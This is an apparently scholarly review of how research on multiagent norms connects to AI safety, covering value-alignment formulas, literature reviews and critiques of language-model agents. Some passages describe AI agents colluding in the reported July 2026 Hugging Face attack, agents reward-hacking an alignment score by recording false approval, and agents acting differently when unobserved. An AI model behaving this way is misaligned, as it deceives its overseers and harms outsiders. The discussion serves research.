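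Montes and Sierra count any rule from a central authority as a norm, so the railway ticket is one. In the 2020 paper's vocabulary, it would more naturally belong to a centralised institution. A reader looking for earlier work on fines set by an authority would therefore turn to that paper's section on centralised institutions and find voting rules, fair division and auctions. The research on norms is in the section on decentralised institutions, although that section also covers rules that a designer imposes in advance.

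Dafoe and colleagues treat the older research as a foundation. They mention formal languages for stating what a society should achieve, methods for checking whether it does, ways to identify the agents without whom it would fail, and ways to deal with non-compliance. They also want algorithms that predict which norms will have the best properties, and agents that can apply a norm in new circumstances and with new partners. Finally, they ask how groups of people and machines come to create and enforce norms together. Montes and Sierra's search for tax rules, published two years later, partly meets the request for algorithms, though for a society of very simple agents.

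They also measured citations between fields, which nobody seems to have done for norms and safety. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the agents' interests coincide, partly conflict or conflict completely. Then they counted how often papers in different fields cite each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research.

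Dafoe and colleagues call the keywords a rough proxy, but the difference is large and suggests a simple reason why machine-learning researchers had little use for norms. Many of the field's famous results came from chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Players in such games have no agreement to keep, so they don't need norms to enforce one. But these games are rare. They cite a classification of games with two players and two options each, which contains 144 distinct games when only the ranking of outcomes counts, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. The same keyword method, with words such as "sanction" and "norm enforcement", would give a first estimate of how often safety papers cite research on norms.

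In the paper, Dafoe and colleagues also ask when better cooperation does harm, as a safety researcher would, and list three worries. Agents that cooperate well can do so at the expense of outsiders, as bidders do when they collude. Some skills that help an agent cooperate, such as understanding others and making credible commitments, also help it threaten others. And cooperation often depends on coercion or competition, as when people keep a contract because a court can punish them for breaking it, so it is hard to encourage cooperation without the other two.

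They tentatively conclude that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, so any harm falls on others. Gains in cooperation also add up, whereas gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, just as two evenly matched chess players stay evenly matched if both improve. They also note that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

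The first of these arguments is the weakest for AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used conventions they had developed themselves to cooperate against a victim outside their group. The attack shows that whether a norm helps the agents who follow it is a separate question from whether the norm is good. Research on norms has mostly asked these questions about societies whose members' interests all count. The attack doesn't refute a claim about broadly shared gains, since Hugging Face had no part in the cooperation.

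Norms remain on at least one later safety agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

### Applying Sierra and colleagues' formula to AI systems

Fazl Barez and Philip Torr, of Oxford's engineering department, attempted a closer connection in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They adopted the degree of alignment, including the example of the 20% income tax, and presented it as a way to measure how well AI systems match human values. Four of their 18 references are research on norms: Sierra and colleagues, Alechina and colleagues, Fagundes and colleagues, and a 2023 paper on promoting several values with norms. Another five are on AI safety: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, Nate Soares and colleagues on machines that resist correction, Alexander Turner and colleagues on agents that seek power, and a proposal by Jan Leike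 and colleagues for training agents on learned rewards.

This reference list is very unusual compared with those of the five norms papers counted earlier, where 2.4 percent of references were to safety work. But Barez and Torr's use of the references is less impressive. They cite Alechina and colleagues, whose paper is about speed cameras and other imperfect monitors, for the remark that human values are a subject for sociology, psychology, philosophy and law. They mention Turner and Skalse to distinguish their own work, which compares norms with values and does not study what agents learn. In the abstract they promise to quantify the alignment of AI systems, but their formula scores norms.

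Barez and Torr mistakenly describe Sierra and colleagues' paper as modelling value alignment with Markov decision processes. Sierra and colleagues use states, actions and a set of possible transitions, which they treat as equally likely, but not the probabilities and rewards that a Markov decision process needs. Barez and Torr's own model has the same three parts, so the label hardly fits it either. Because Markov decision processes are the standard language of reinforcement learning, the label makes the formula look closer to machine learning than it is.

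Barez and Torr also changed how the scores are averaged, without saying so. Sierra and colleagues average over all transitions on all paths, while Barez and Torr average within each path first and then over the paths. The two methods agree if all paths have the same length, as in Sierra and colleagues' ten-round games, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

Suppose a norm allows two paths. One has a single transition, a crash that scores −1, and the other has nine transitions that score +0.1 each. Pooling all the transitions gives (−1 + 0.9) ÷ 10 = −0.01, so the norm looks almost neutral. Averaging by path gives (−1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = −0.45, so it looks terrible. Now suppose the short path scores +0.1 and the crash comes at the end of the long path. Pooling still gives −0.01, but averaging by path gives about +0.04. The new formula, which averages by path, therefore penalizes an early crash on a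 short path more than pooling does, and a late crash on a long path less. A designer would want to choose between the two deliberately.

A third problem is that Barez and Torr's sign convention is inconsistent. In one passage, they write that a positive number means the first of two states is better. The rest of their paper only works if a positive number means the second state is better, as in Sierra and colleagues' work. Under the first convention, a norm that led to accidents would count as aligned with safety.

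They made one addition. Sierra and colleagues had left open how to turn the relevant properties of a state into a preference. Barez and Torr write that the preference for value *v* should depend on the probability that each state has those properties:

Preference(s, s′) = f(P(s has the properties), P(s′ has the properties))

They don't define *f*. The obvious candidate is the second probability minus the first, so a move from a certainly safe state to one that is safe with probability 0.8 would score −0.2.

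### A self-driving car and the figure of −0.22

The Oxford paper's new example is a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Driving slowly keeps a safe car safe with probability 0.9. Driving fast makes a safe car unsafe with probability 0.8 and puts an unsafe car in an accident with probability 0.6. Barez and Torr compare two norms, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". Moving from safe to unsafe scores −0.2 on safety, and moving from unsafe to an accident scores −0.4.

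They give the slow norm a score of 0 because the car stays safe. For the fast norm, they report four possible paths and an average of around −0.22, but they don't list the paths or show the calculation.

The natural reading is that the car starts out safe, drives fast for two steps, and stays in the same state whenever the worse outcome doesn't happen. That does produce four paths.

| Path | Average score per step | Probability |
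|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe, accident | −0.30 | 0.48 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Safe, safe, safe | 0 | 0.04 |

The norm scores −0.125 if all four paths count equally, as assumed in the paper, and about −0.19 if they are weighted by probability, so neither method gives −0.22. A different set of paths comes closer, with a mean of −0.225. It consists of one step that leaves the car safe (average 0), one from safe to unsafe (−0.2), one from unsafe to accident (−0.4), and the two bad steps in a row (−0.3). Nothing in the paper confirms that Barez and Torr counted this way, and it would mean that some paths begin with the car already unsafe.

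The ranking stays the same in every version, since the fast norm always scores below zero. But the slow norm's score of 0 leaves out the remaining 10 percent of cases, in which driving slowly does not keep the car safe. If the car becomes unsafe in those cases, the slow norm scores −0.02 in the first step.

Barez and Torr add that one could evaluate efficiency in a similar way, but these three states don't allow it. Preferences compare states, and the "safe" state doesn't record how fast the car went, so a slow trip and a fast one that both end safely get the same score. The designer would first have to add something like the distance covered to the description of each state.

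The paper acknowledges several of the model's limits, including its fixed transitions, the unmanageable number of paths in a large system and the lack of any empirical test. It also suggests weighting the paths by what the agent actually does, which would make it a real link between the two fields. If a car under the slow norm drives fast on one trip in ten, its score, using the table's weighted figure and 0 for slow trips, would be 0.1 × −0.19, or about −0.02. A perfectly obedient car would score 0. Safety researchers want to know this difference, and the formula for norms can express it given a policy learned by a real agent.

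### A review of 172 articles

The broadest attempt to cover both literatures is *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, by Jack McKinlay, Marina De Vos and two colleagues. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, three times. The first search combined phrases such as "value alignment" and "human preference" with words for AI or agents, and returned 535 papers. The second covered virtue ethics and social contracts, and returned 138.

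They added the third search in February 2024, after their early reading convinced them that value alignment should be considered from a multi-agent perspective. It required one of the same value-alignment phrases together with "Multi Agent System" or "Agent Based". It returned 53 papers, and they kept eight because they already had the others or judged them irrelevant. The three searches add up to 726 papers, but the review gives a total of 734.

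The third search still didn't include the word "norm", so it could find a paper on choosing or enforcing norms only if its authors also wrote about value alignment, value-based reasoning or human preferences. McKinlay and colleagues may also have missed papers by writing "multi agent" as two words, since many people in the field write "multiagent". However, when they chose which articles to read in full, they decided to include work on social, normative or organisational alignment, which few reviews do.

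One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 articles and the full text of 85. They labeled each relevant passage and grouped the labels into six larger themes.

| Theme | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Drivers and approaches | Why people study value alignment, and with which disciplines |
| Challenges | How to express priorities and put ethical theories into machines |
| Values | How values depend on context, change and conflict |
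| Cognitive processes | How people and machines learn values and decide with them |
| Human-agent teaming | How people and machines share information and adapt to each other |
| Design and development | Who has a stake in a system, and how to test it |

The motives for this work come largely from AI safety. About a quarter of the articles in the first pass cite Bostrom, and the reviewers discuss reward hacking and agents that resist correction as reasons for concern. The most prominent method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also comes from AI safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others developed it so that a machine learns what a person wants while working with them. Research on norms supplies much of the material on values and design. An article by Noriega and colleagues on designing ethical online institutions provided more coded passages than any other article in each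 of these two themes.

McKinlay and colleagues found it hard to fit the two fields together. A 2020 paper by Serramia and colleagues, in which a country ranks its values and selects rules for an airport border, defines value alignment in terms of preferences over norms. McKinlay and colleagues write that this definition "seems far removed from the others in the literature", though it is ordinary to a norms researcher.

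The reviewers borrow two terms from a paper given at AAMAS in 2023. Micro alignment is between two agents, usually a person and a machine, while macro alignment involves more than two and relies on mechanisms such as norms. Most of the articles in the review consider only micro alignment. Many used a utility function to represent one person's values, and the reviewers were especially critical of how few tried to combine the functions of several people.

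They then suggest that existing work on constructing norms "is not being properly integrated into the value alignment literature". They think this may be because norms researchers don't call their work value alignment, or because researchers who default to machine learning overlook work that doesn't use neural networks. Both explanations are guesses, but they made them after reading a large sample of the literature. They recommend aligning more than two agents as a relatively easy place to start, given the existing work on norms.

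### Does the review combine the two or only list them?

McKinlay and colleagues mostly put the two literatures side by side without connecting them. The clearest exception is their advice on where an agent's values should come from. An agent could have no values except to satisfy the people around it, inferring what they want from the situation, or designers could build in a few clear values and explicit methods for interpreting them. McKinlay and colleagues prefer the second option because the first is "flexible but unpredictable". They take the concern about unpredictable agents from safety research and use it to argue for the kind of design that norms researchers practise.

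This contradicts Russell, who warned designers against putting in values. The reviewers cite him among authors who support building uncertainty into moral decisions, so the review contains both positions without choosing between them. As a compromise, a marketplace could fix the rule that sellers must not deceive buyers, while its agents remained uncertain about what a particular buyer would find misleading. Someone would still have to decide which values are clear enough to fix.

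Their second contribution is to treat value alignment as a process that never finishes. People identify values and make them usable, then monitor and correct the system, after which they may have to start again. The reviewers distinguish three speeds at which values shift. Context can change from one decision to the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a relative in the corridor. Individuals change more slowly, like a social media user who once wanted entertainment and now wants to protect their mental health. A society's values change most slowly, over years, decades or centuries, as with duelling, which was once a proper answer to an insult and is now a crime in many countries.

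The degree of alignment handles the first two poorly. It takes preferences as fixed and returns one number, so a norm that scored well for the entertained user would keep its score after the user changed their mind, until someone noticed and recalculated it. The reviewers ask how often to check for such changes and suggest that studies of how norms emerge might help, since norms represent the values of a group.

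Both fields test their methods poorly. Most evaluations in the review rely on simulations or proofs, and researchers usually invent a new scenario or reuse their own, so nobody can compare methods. In the "public civility game", designed by researchers close to the Barcelona group, an agent has to learn to throw a bag of rubbish in the bin and not in another agent's path. The reviewers accept that the game can confirm that an agent learned the desired behaviour, but object that no reasonable person would want the alternative. A better test would have two defensible answers that depend on whose values count. The tax rules of Montes and Sierra come closer to this, because equality and fairness conflict.

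The review has gaps where the two literatures are hardest to connect. It searched Scopus, which leaves out most workshops and many computer-science conferences, so it underrepresents norms researchers, who often publish at workshops first. The reviewers also excluded online forums because posts there may not face the same scrutiny as academic work, and this underrepresents safety researchers. They add that the forums would show how the people who align many modern AI systems think.

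The review's reference list includes neither Sierra and colleagues' paper on scoring norms nor Montes and Sierra's article on tax rules. The first had appeared only at a workshop and as a preprint, so its absence is not surprising. The absence of the second is harder to explain, because it appeared in a journal and has "value-aligned" in its title. The reviewers may still have read it, since they analysed 172 articles but their reference list has only 143 entries.

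Even so, its reference list is far more mixed than those of the five norms papers counted earlier. Under the same definition of AI safety, at least 18 of the 143 references (about 13 percent) are to safety research, and at least seven are to norms research. The paper ends with a JAIR reproducibility checklist, so the authors evidently had in mind a journal that publishes norms research and is open to work from the rest of AI.

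The reference list also shows that some connections already existed at AAMAS. In 2022 the conference published a paper by Parand Alamdari and colleagues on avoiding negative side effects in reinforcement learning, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That year it also published a method by Markus Peschl and colleagues for teaching an agent human norms through learned rewards. In 2023 it published a three-page paper by Mechergui and Sreedharan that re-examines value alignment as a problem of mismatched goals.

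A longer paper with nearly the same title, *Goal Alignment* (2023), cites Montes and Sierra's article on tax rules and a paper by Serramia and colleagues, as well as Russell's *Human Compatible*. It also cites work on whether chimpanzees understand what others are thinking, and on how a program can recognise a person's plan from their actions. Such work can help determine what a person expects of a machine, a question that could belong to either field. A count of how often safety topics appear in norms researchers' venues could start with the AAMAS proceedings of those two years.

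## Have language-model agents brought the two fields closer?

Language-model agents have given the two fields a common subject, but so far they have changed what researchers study more than whom they cite. Until a few years ago, most safety researchers worried about one trained model at a time, and most norms researchers wrote about simple, predictable simulated agents. Then developers began connecting language models to tools and to each other. Safety researchers now have to explain what groups of agents do, as they did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Meanwhile, developers have adopted terms from multiagent research, including "agent" and "multi-agent system", but few of its findings.

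Several multiagent researchers have complained about this in print. Their complaints are mostly directed at people who build agents, so they are weaker evidence about AI safety researchers than they may seem.

### Four criticisms from multiagent researchers

The most detailed complaint is *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which argues that many systems built from several language models lack basic features of a multiagent system, such as autonomy and social interaction. Its authors include Michael Wooldridge and Philip Torr, who co-wrote *Measuring Value Alignment*. It was published as a position paper at NeurIPS, where machine-learning researchers were likely to see it.

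La Malfa and colleagues' first criticism is about social ability. In the multiagent tradition, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and deals with other agents. They accept that language models can do the first two. But developers mostly train each model alone to answer a user, then give it a role through a prompt and have a central program, called an orchestrator, pass its output to the next model. Some of these systems work more like an ensemble, a standard way of combining independent predictions. They also cite a survey that attributed 37 percent of failures in such systems to poor coordination or "misalignment" between agents. A safety researcher could easily misread "misalignment", which here means that agents work at cross purposes, whatever their developers intended.

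The second criticism is that designers build the environment around language models. Designers of older multiagent systems assumed little about who would take part, while designers of newer ones assume that every participant reads and writes text. La Malfa and colleagues classified about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluations, published between 2023 and April 2025, by features such as how much agents can observe and how predictable their environment is. The vast majority represent the environment as text, and most assume that it is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Language models break this assumption, often even when their randomness setting is zero. A designer can write a guardrail that always triggers on a given event, but can't guarantee how a model will respond to it. The papers come from one category of one online list,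 so they are better evidence of how researchers test agents than of how companies use them.

The third criticism concerns timing and communication. Agents in a real system often act at their own pace, so an agent may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch. Older systems handle this by storing the data or telling the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works on language-model agents that explicitly model or discuss such asynchronous interaction, which they compare with a list of more than 1,400 articles on these systems.

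Dividing the two numbers gives 1.6 percent, but this isn't a measured rate. The 22 works came from their own search, and they do not report how many of the 1,400 articles they checked. If they missed nine asynchronous works for each one they found, the share would be about 16 percent. Counting papers may also understate the use of asynchronous methods, because five of the 22 are general frameworks, and many developers may build on one framework, such as Microsoft's AutoGen.

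Timing also matters for enforcing norms, although La Malfa and colleagues don't discuss this. The simulation in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* proceeds in rounds, but on a real platform, agents would keep acting while a check was running. If the check took ten seconds and the accused advertiser posted once a second, it would post about ten more advertisements before the platform could remove it. Suspending the accused during the check would prevent this, but would also let a false accuser silence a competitor for ten seconds at a time.

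La Malfa and colleagues object that natural language is an inefficient and ambiguous way for agents to communicate. For example, "A car is coming" may be information or a warning. Languages that multiagent researchers designed in the 1990s, such as KQML, label each message by its purpose, so the receiver doesn't have to guess.

Their last criticism is that researchers report surprising group behaviour without measuring it. They examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, and only a few define a clear metric for it. They suggest separating behaviour that relates to the agents' given objective, such as an agent hacking its reward function when it should maximise productivity, from behaviour that serves a new objective that arises by itself in the group.

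This comes close to the distinction safety researchers draw between reward hacking and learning the wrong goal. La Malfa and colleagues reach it through economics and the philosophy of emergence, and their 137 references include no work on reward hacking. They warn others against reinventing existing ideas, but they seem to have partly reinvented this one.

None of the paper's references is mainly about norms either. The paper gives a good deal of advice about message formats and concurrent programs, but none about choosing a fine or monitoring a rule.

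The July 2026 attack makes the first criticism look dated, because hundreds of agents coordinated without an orchestrator, using a message board nobody had meant them to have. But it makes the fourth criticism look stronger, because the investigators had to reconstruct the group's behaviour from its messages afterwards.

### Is "agentic AI" a new name for an old field?

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), Vicent Botti, a multiagent researcher in Valencia, argues that "agentic AI" usually means an intelligent agent and "multiagentic" a multiagent system, and that both terms make old ideas look new. One of his examples is an IBM web page that illustrates agentic AI with a smart home, where a central system coordinates a thermostat agent, a lighting agent and agents for the appliances to meet the owner's goal of saving energy. Multiagent researchers would recognise this as an ordinary multiagent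 system.

Botti worries that people who don't connect the new terms with the old field will repeat its mistakes. In the late 1990s, agent researchers realised that agents from different makers could hardly work together without common standards. Dozens of new frameworks for language-model agents now raise the same problem. Botti considers Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside systems, a step in the right direction.

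Botti's evidence about the new terms comes largely from company explainers and blog posts, so it is a better guide to how companies describe their products than to what their engineers read. He does mention safety, writing that researchers have long discussed how to limit an agent's autonomy and that frameworks exist for building ethical constraints into its decisions. But he addresses this advice to developers, too.

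In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia and Frank Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden list ten concepts from the AAMAS community and judge how far current language-model agents use each.

| Concept | What it involves | Use in current agents, according to Dignum and Dignum |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention architecture | The agent stores its beliefs, goals and commitments explicitly | Not explicit |
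| Communication protocols | Messages have a fixed structure and meaning | Ad hoc, in natural language |
| Mechanism design | Rules lead self-interested agents to act in desirable ways | Rarely applied |
| Multi-agent planning | Agents make joint plans and divide the work | Shallow |
| Negotiation and argumentation | Agents bargain over goals, actions and resources | Absent |
| Norms, institutions and roles | Social norms or institutional rules govern the agents | Not modelled |
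| Trust and reputation | Agents track how reliable others have been | Absent |
| Social choice | Agents decide as a group, for example by voting | Not used |
| Game theory | Agents reason about what others will choose | Minimal |
| Theory of mind | Agents model what others believe and want | Very rudimentary |

These are expert judgements with no count to support them, and some may soon be out of date. Ye and Steinhardt's platform, for instance, already gives language-model agents reputations and lets them report norm violations.

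Like Boella and colleagues, who use the example of an ambulance driver, the Dignums stress that people sometimes have good reason to break a norm. In their example, a man speeds to the hospital because his partner is about to give birth. Norms also depend on context. A secretary brings coffee to a meeting when the boss asks, but may refuse to bring it to the boss's home. Developers tend to assume that language models will learn such distinctions from their training data. The Dignums doubt this, because violations are rare and varied and the data come mainly from Western societies. They do not test the claim, and the drive to the hospital is a poor example, since people have written about such cases so often that a model has probably learned the exception. An unusual exception in one particular company would be a better test.

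The Dignums also partly blame their own community, which they write "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". Botti asks agent researchers to update their tools, but neither he nor La Malfa and colleagues admit fault as directly.

### Developers and safety researchers are different people

All three papers support the claim that developers of language-model agents neglect multiagent research, but none examines what AI safety researchers read. The two groups are easy to confuse because the same companies employ both. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, criticise guides to building agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies also employ safety researchers, who may never have worked on those guides.

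The claim about safety researchers needs its own evidence. The best available evidence is that the few safety reference lists counted earlier, including Ye and Steinhardt's, contain no research on norms. There are exceptions, such as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. La Malfa and colleagues also have limited evidence for their claim that company frameworks cite only machine-learning research, since they link to just three company documents.

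The Dignums come closest to connecting the two claims. They write that ignoring how agents interact leaves critical gaps in safety, accountability and governance, because many risks come from agents acting together. They also cite the UK AI Safety Institute on the lack of agreed ways to evaluate agents and on new security weaknesses. These points give safety researchers a reason to read multiagent research, but they aren't evidence that safety researchers don't already read it.

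A developer who doesn't know the older work may build a slow or unreliable product, and customers will notice. A safety researcher who doesn't know it may give a laboratory or regulator advice that leaves out a useful safeguard, and that omission is much harder to notice.

### How much of the older work would transfer?

A developer could reply that the older results were made for much weaker agents. Most of this argument comes from Botti. Traditional agents often had only a fixed library of plans, while a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out. Platforms for building agents, such as JADE and JACK, also developed very slowly, whereas developers now have dozens to choose from. The developer could conclude that methods for coordinating the old agents may not help much with the new ones.

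La Malfa and colleagues consider the related objection that most practical uses don't need an open society of agents. Companies recommend simple workflows in which people decide the order of steps in advance. If an orchestrator can manage four agents that write and test software, theories of negotiation add little.

Botti replies that the basic problems stay the same however capable the agents are. Agents still have to act without constant supervision, respond to changes and communicate, and they can still interfere with each other. He proposes combining the two kinds of system, for example by using a language model as the planner inside a traditional agent.

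Dignum and Dignum propose much the same. Their example is an agent that books flights to a conference. It may book sensible flights one time and the next time choose a return on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. They would have a traditional agent define a correct result and check for it, while the language model handles the practical details. They argue that a wrong action is in some sense worse than no action, because other agents may build on the mistake before the user notices, and then someone has to work out which actions to undo.

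Whether this is right depends on how often the flexible agent errs and how much harm its errors do. Suppose a flexible agent completes 95 percent of tasks correctly and gets the other 5 percent wrong, while a cautious agent completes 70 percent and asks its user about the rest. If a completed task is worth 1, a question 0 and an error −10, the flexible agent averages 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and the cautious one 0.70. The two break even when an error is worth −5. If the flexible agent's error rate falls to 1 percent, they break even at −29. As models improve, the argument for the cautious design therefore applies to fewer tasks, mainly those where mistakes are very harmful or impossible to undo, which are also the tasks that worry safety researchers most.

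The reply works better for some items in the Dignums' table than for others. A belief-desire-intention architecture describes the inside of an agent, and a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Some messages in the older communication languages raise a similar problem because they describe what the sender believes, which is hard to check in a language model. Norms, auctions, reputation and Singh's social commitments transfer more easily because they mostly concern what agents do, though the size of a fine may still need adjusting for language models.

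### What norms researchers discussed at AAMAS in 2026

In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, the abstract of an AAMAS keynote, Wooldridge (2026) is much more cheerful than in the paper he wrote with La Malfa. He recalls that the field began with the image of a team of experts who together solve a problem none could solve alone. Language models, he writes, have "given new life to our old dream". His example is DeepMind's co-Scientist, which he describes as structured exactly as researchers envisaged decades ago. He asks what lessons three decades of multiagent research hold for the new agents. The abstract mentions neither norms nor safety, so it shows interest in language models but not in the literature on their dangers.

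Ajmeri and colleagues took a different direction at the same conference. Their main text deals with alignment throughout but does not discuss language models. They study organisations in which each member is a person or company paired with a software agent that acts for it. The person or company remains accountable, and its accountability grows with the agent's autonomy. An organisation is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can act on their values without breaking the norms.

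Norms and values can conflict in several ways. A rule may require vaccination although a member objects, or a pandemic rule may stay in force after the pandemic has ended. One person's values may also conflict with the group's, as when a lung patient shares an office with people who don't wear masks. An organisation can respond by revising its norms, and members can respond by reflecting on their values. If only the organisation adapts, it may have to change its rules for every passing demand. If members never reconsider their values, the rules may become ever more rigid or complicated.

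Ajmeri and colleagues want researchers to find the threshold at which changing values force norms to change, and the threshold at which norms permanently change what people value. Norms that change too slowly may become irrelevant, but if they change too quickly, members may be unable to coordinate.

They come close to AI safety when they point out that existing measures can't distinguish members who comply out of conviction from those who comply out of fear of sanctions. For a trained agent, this resembles the question of whether it would still behave well if it thought nobody was watching. Safety researchers have worked on that question for years but haven't answered it.

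Some of Ajmeri and colleagues' proposals would alarm a safety researcher. For example, they suggest that organisations and their members include measures of misalignment in the objectives they optimise. Suppose 100 members follow a mask rule, and 60 of them approve of it. If the measure is the share of members whose behaviour fits both the rule and their values, the score is 60 percent. The organisation could raise it to 100 percent by changing the rule or by persuading the other 40 members. But each member has an agent that learns and represents their values, and the agents of those 40 could also raise the score through reward hacking, by recording that their owners now approve when their views haven't changed. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents to ask their owners when necessary and want people to be able to audit the process, which would catch some of this.

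They also propose that members test the limits of norms by committing small violations that serve a value and justifying those violations afterwards. In a human organisation this is a sensible way to find bad rules. With AI agents, the organisation would have to trust the agents' judgement of which violations are small.

### How risk researchers have taken up norms

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents want compatible outcomes but fail to achieve them. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including differences in what agents know, difficulty in making credible commitments, and security weaknesses that exist only because agents interact.

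Research on norms can help with each kind of failure. Conventions, such as driving on the right, prevent miscoordination, and sanctions limit conflict over shared resources such as fisheries. Collusion is a harder case for norms researchers, because colluding agents may have an effective norm of their own, such as never bidding against each other.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, which Paul Darius and two colleagues wrote at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, treats Hammond and colleagues' report as the most closely related study. It concentrates on harm to large parts of society and develops two scenarios, one about an electricity grid run by AI agents and one about a welfare system. The background to the welfare scenario includes several pages on normative multiagent systems. These pages explain, among other things, that a norm can spread when an adviser broadcasts it, when agents imitate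 successful agents or learn from their own experience, or when rewards and punishments support it. Darius and colleagues rely heavily on one review of the field, by Cordova and colleagues, but they use its ideas to build their argument.

In their welfare scenario, citizens' agents apply for benefits and government agents assess the applications. One government agent marks a claimant as a high fraud risk, perhaps because of their neighbourhood. Other agencies' agents receive the mark without the data behind it and treat it as a fact. Agents trained on similar data reach similar conclusions and take each other's agreement as confirmation. Eventually the agencies grade citizens by a shared norm that nobody designed.

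A hypothetical example shows why the agreement is misleading. Suppose each of three agencies wrongly marks 5 percent of honest claimants. If they judge independently, all three will mark about 12 of every 100,000 honest claimants. If the second and third agencies copy the first, all three will mark 5,000. An official would be right to take three marks seriously if the agencies judged independently, but badly wrong to count them as three if two of the agencies copied the other.

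Darius and colleagues present this as a possible future and write that, to their knowledge, no welfare system uses such agents yet. But the first step has a precedent in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It used data including place of residence and household size, and could share its risk assessments with other agencies.

Norms researchers usually propose norms as a remedy, but in the welfare scenario a norm causes the harm. Some of their measures would not detect this. For example, research on how norms emerge treats a norm as successful once enough agents adopt it, and the agencies' rule for grading citizens would meet that threshold.
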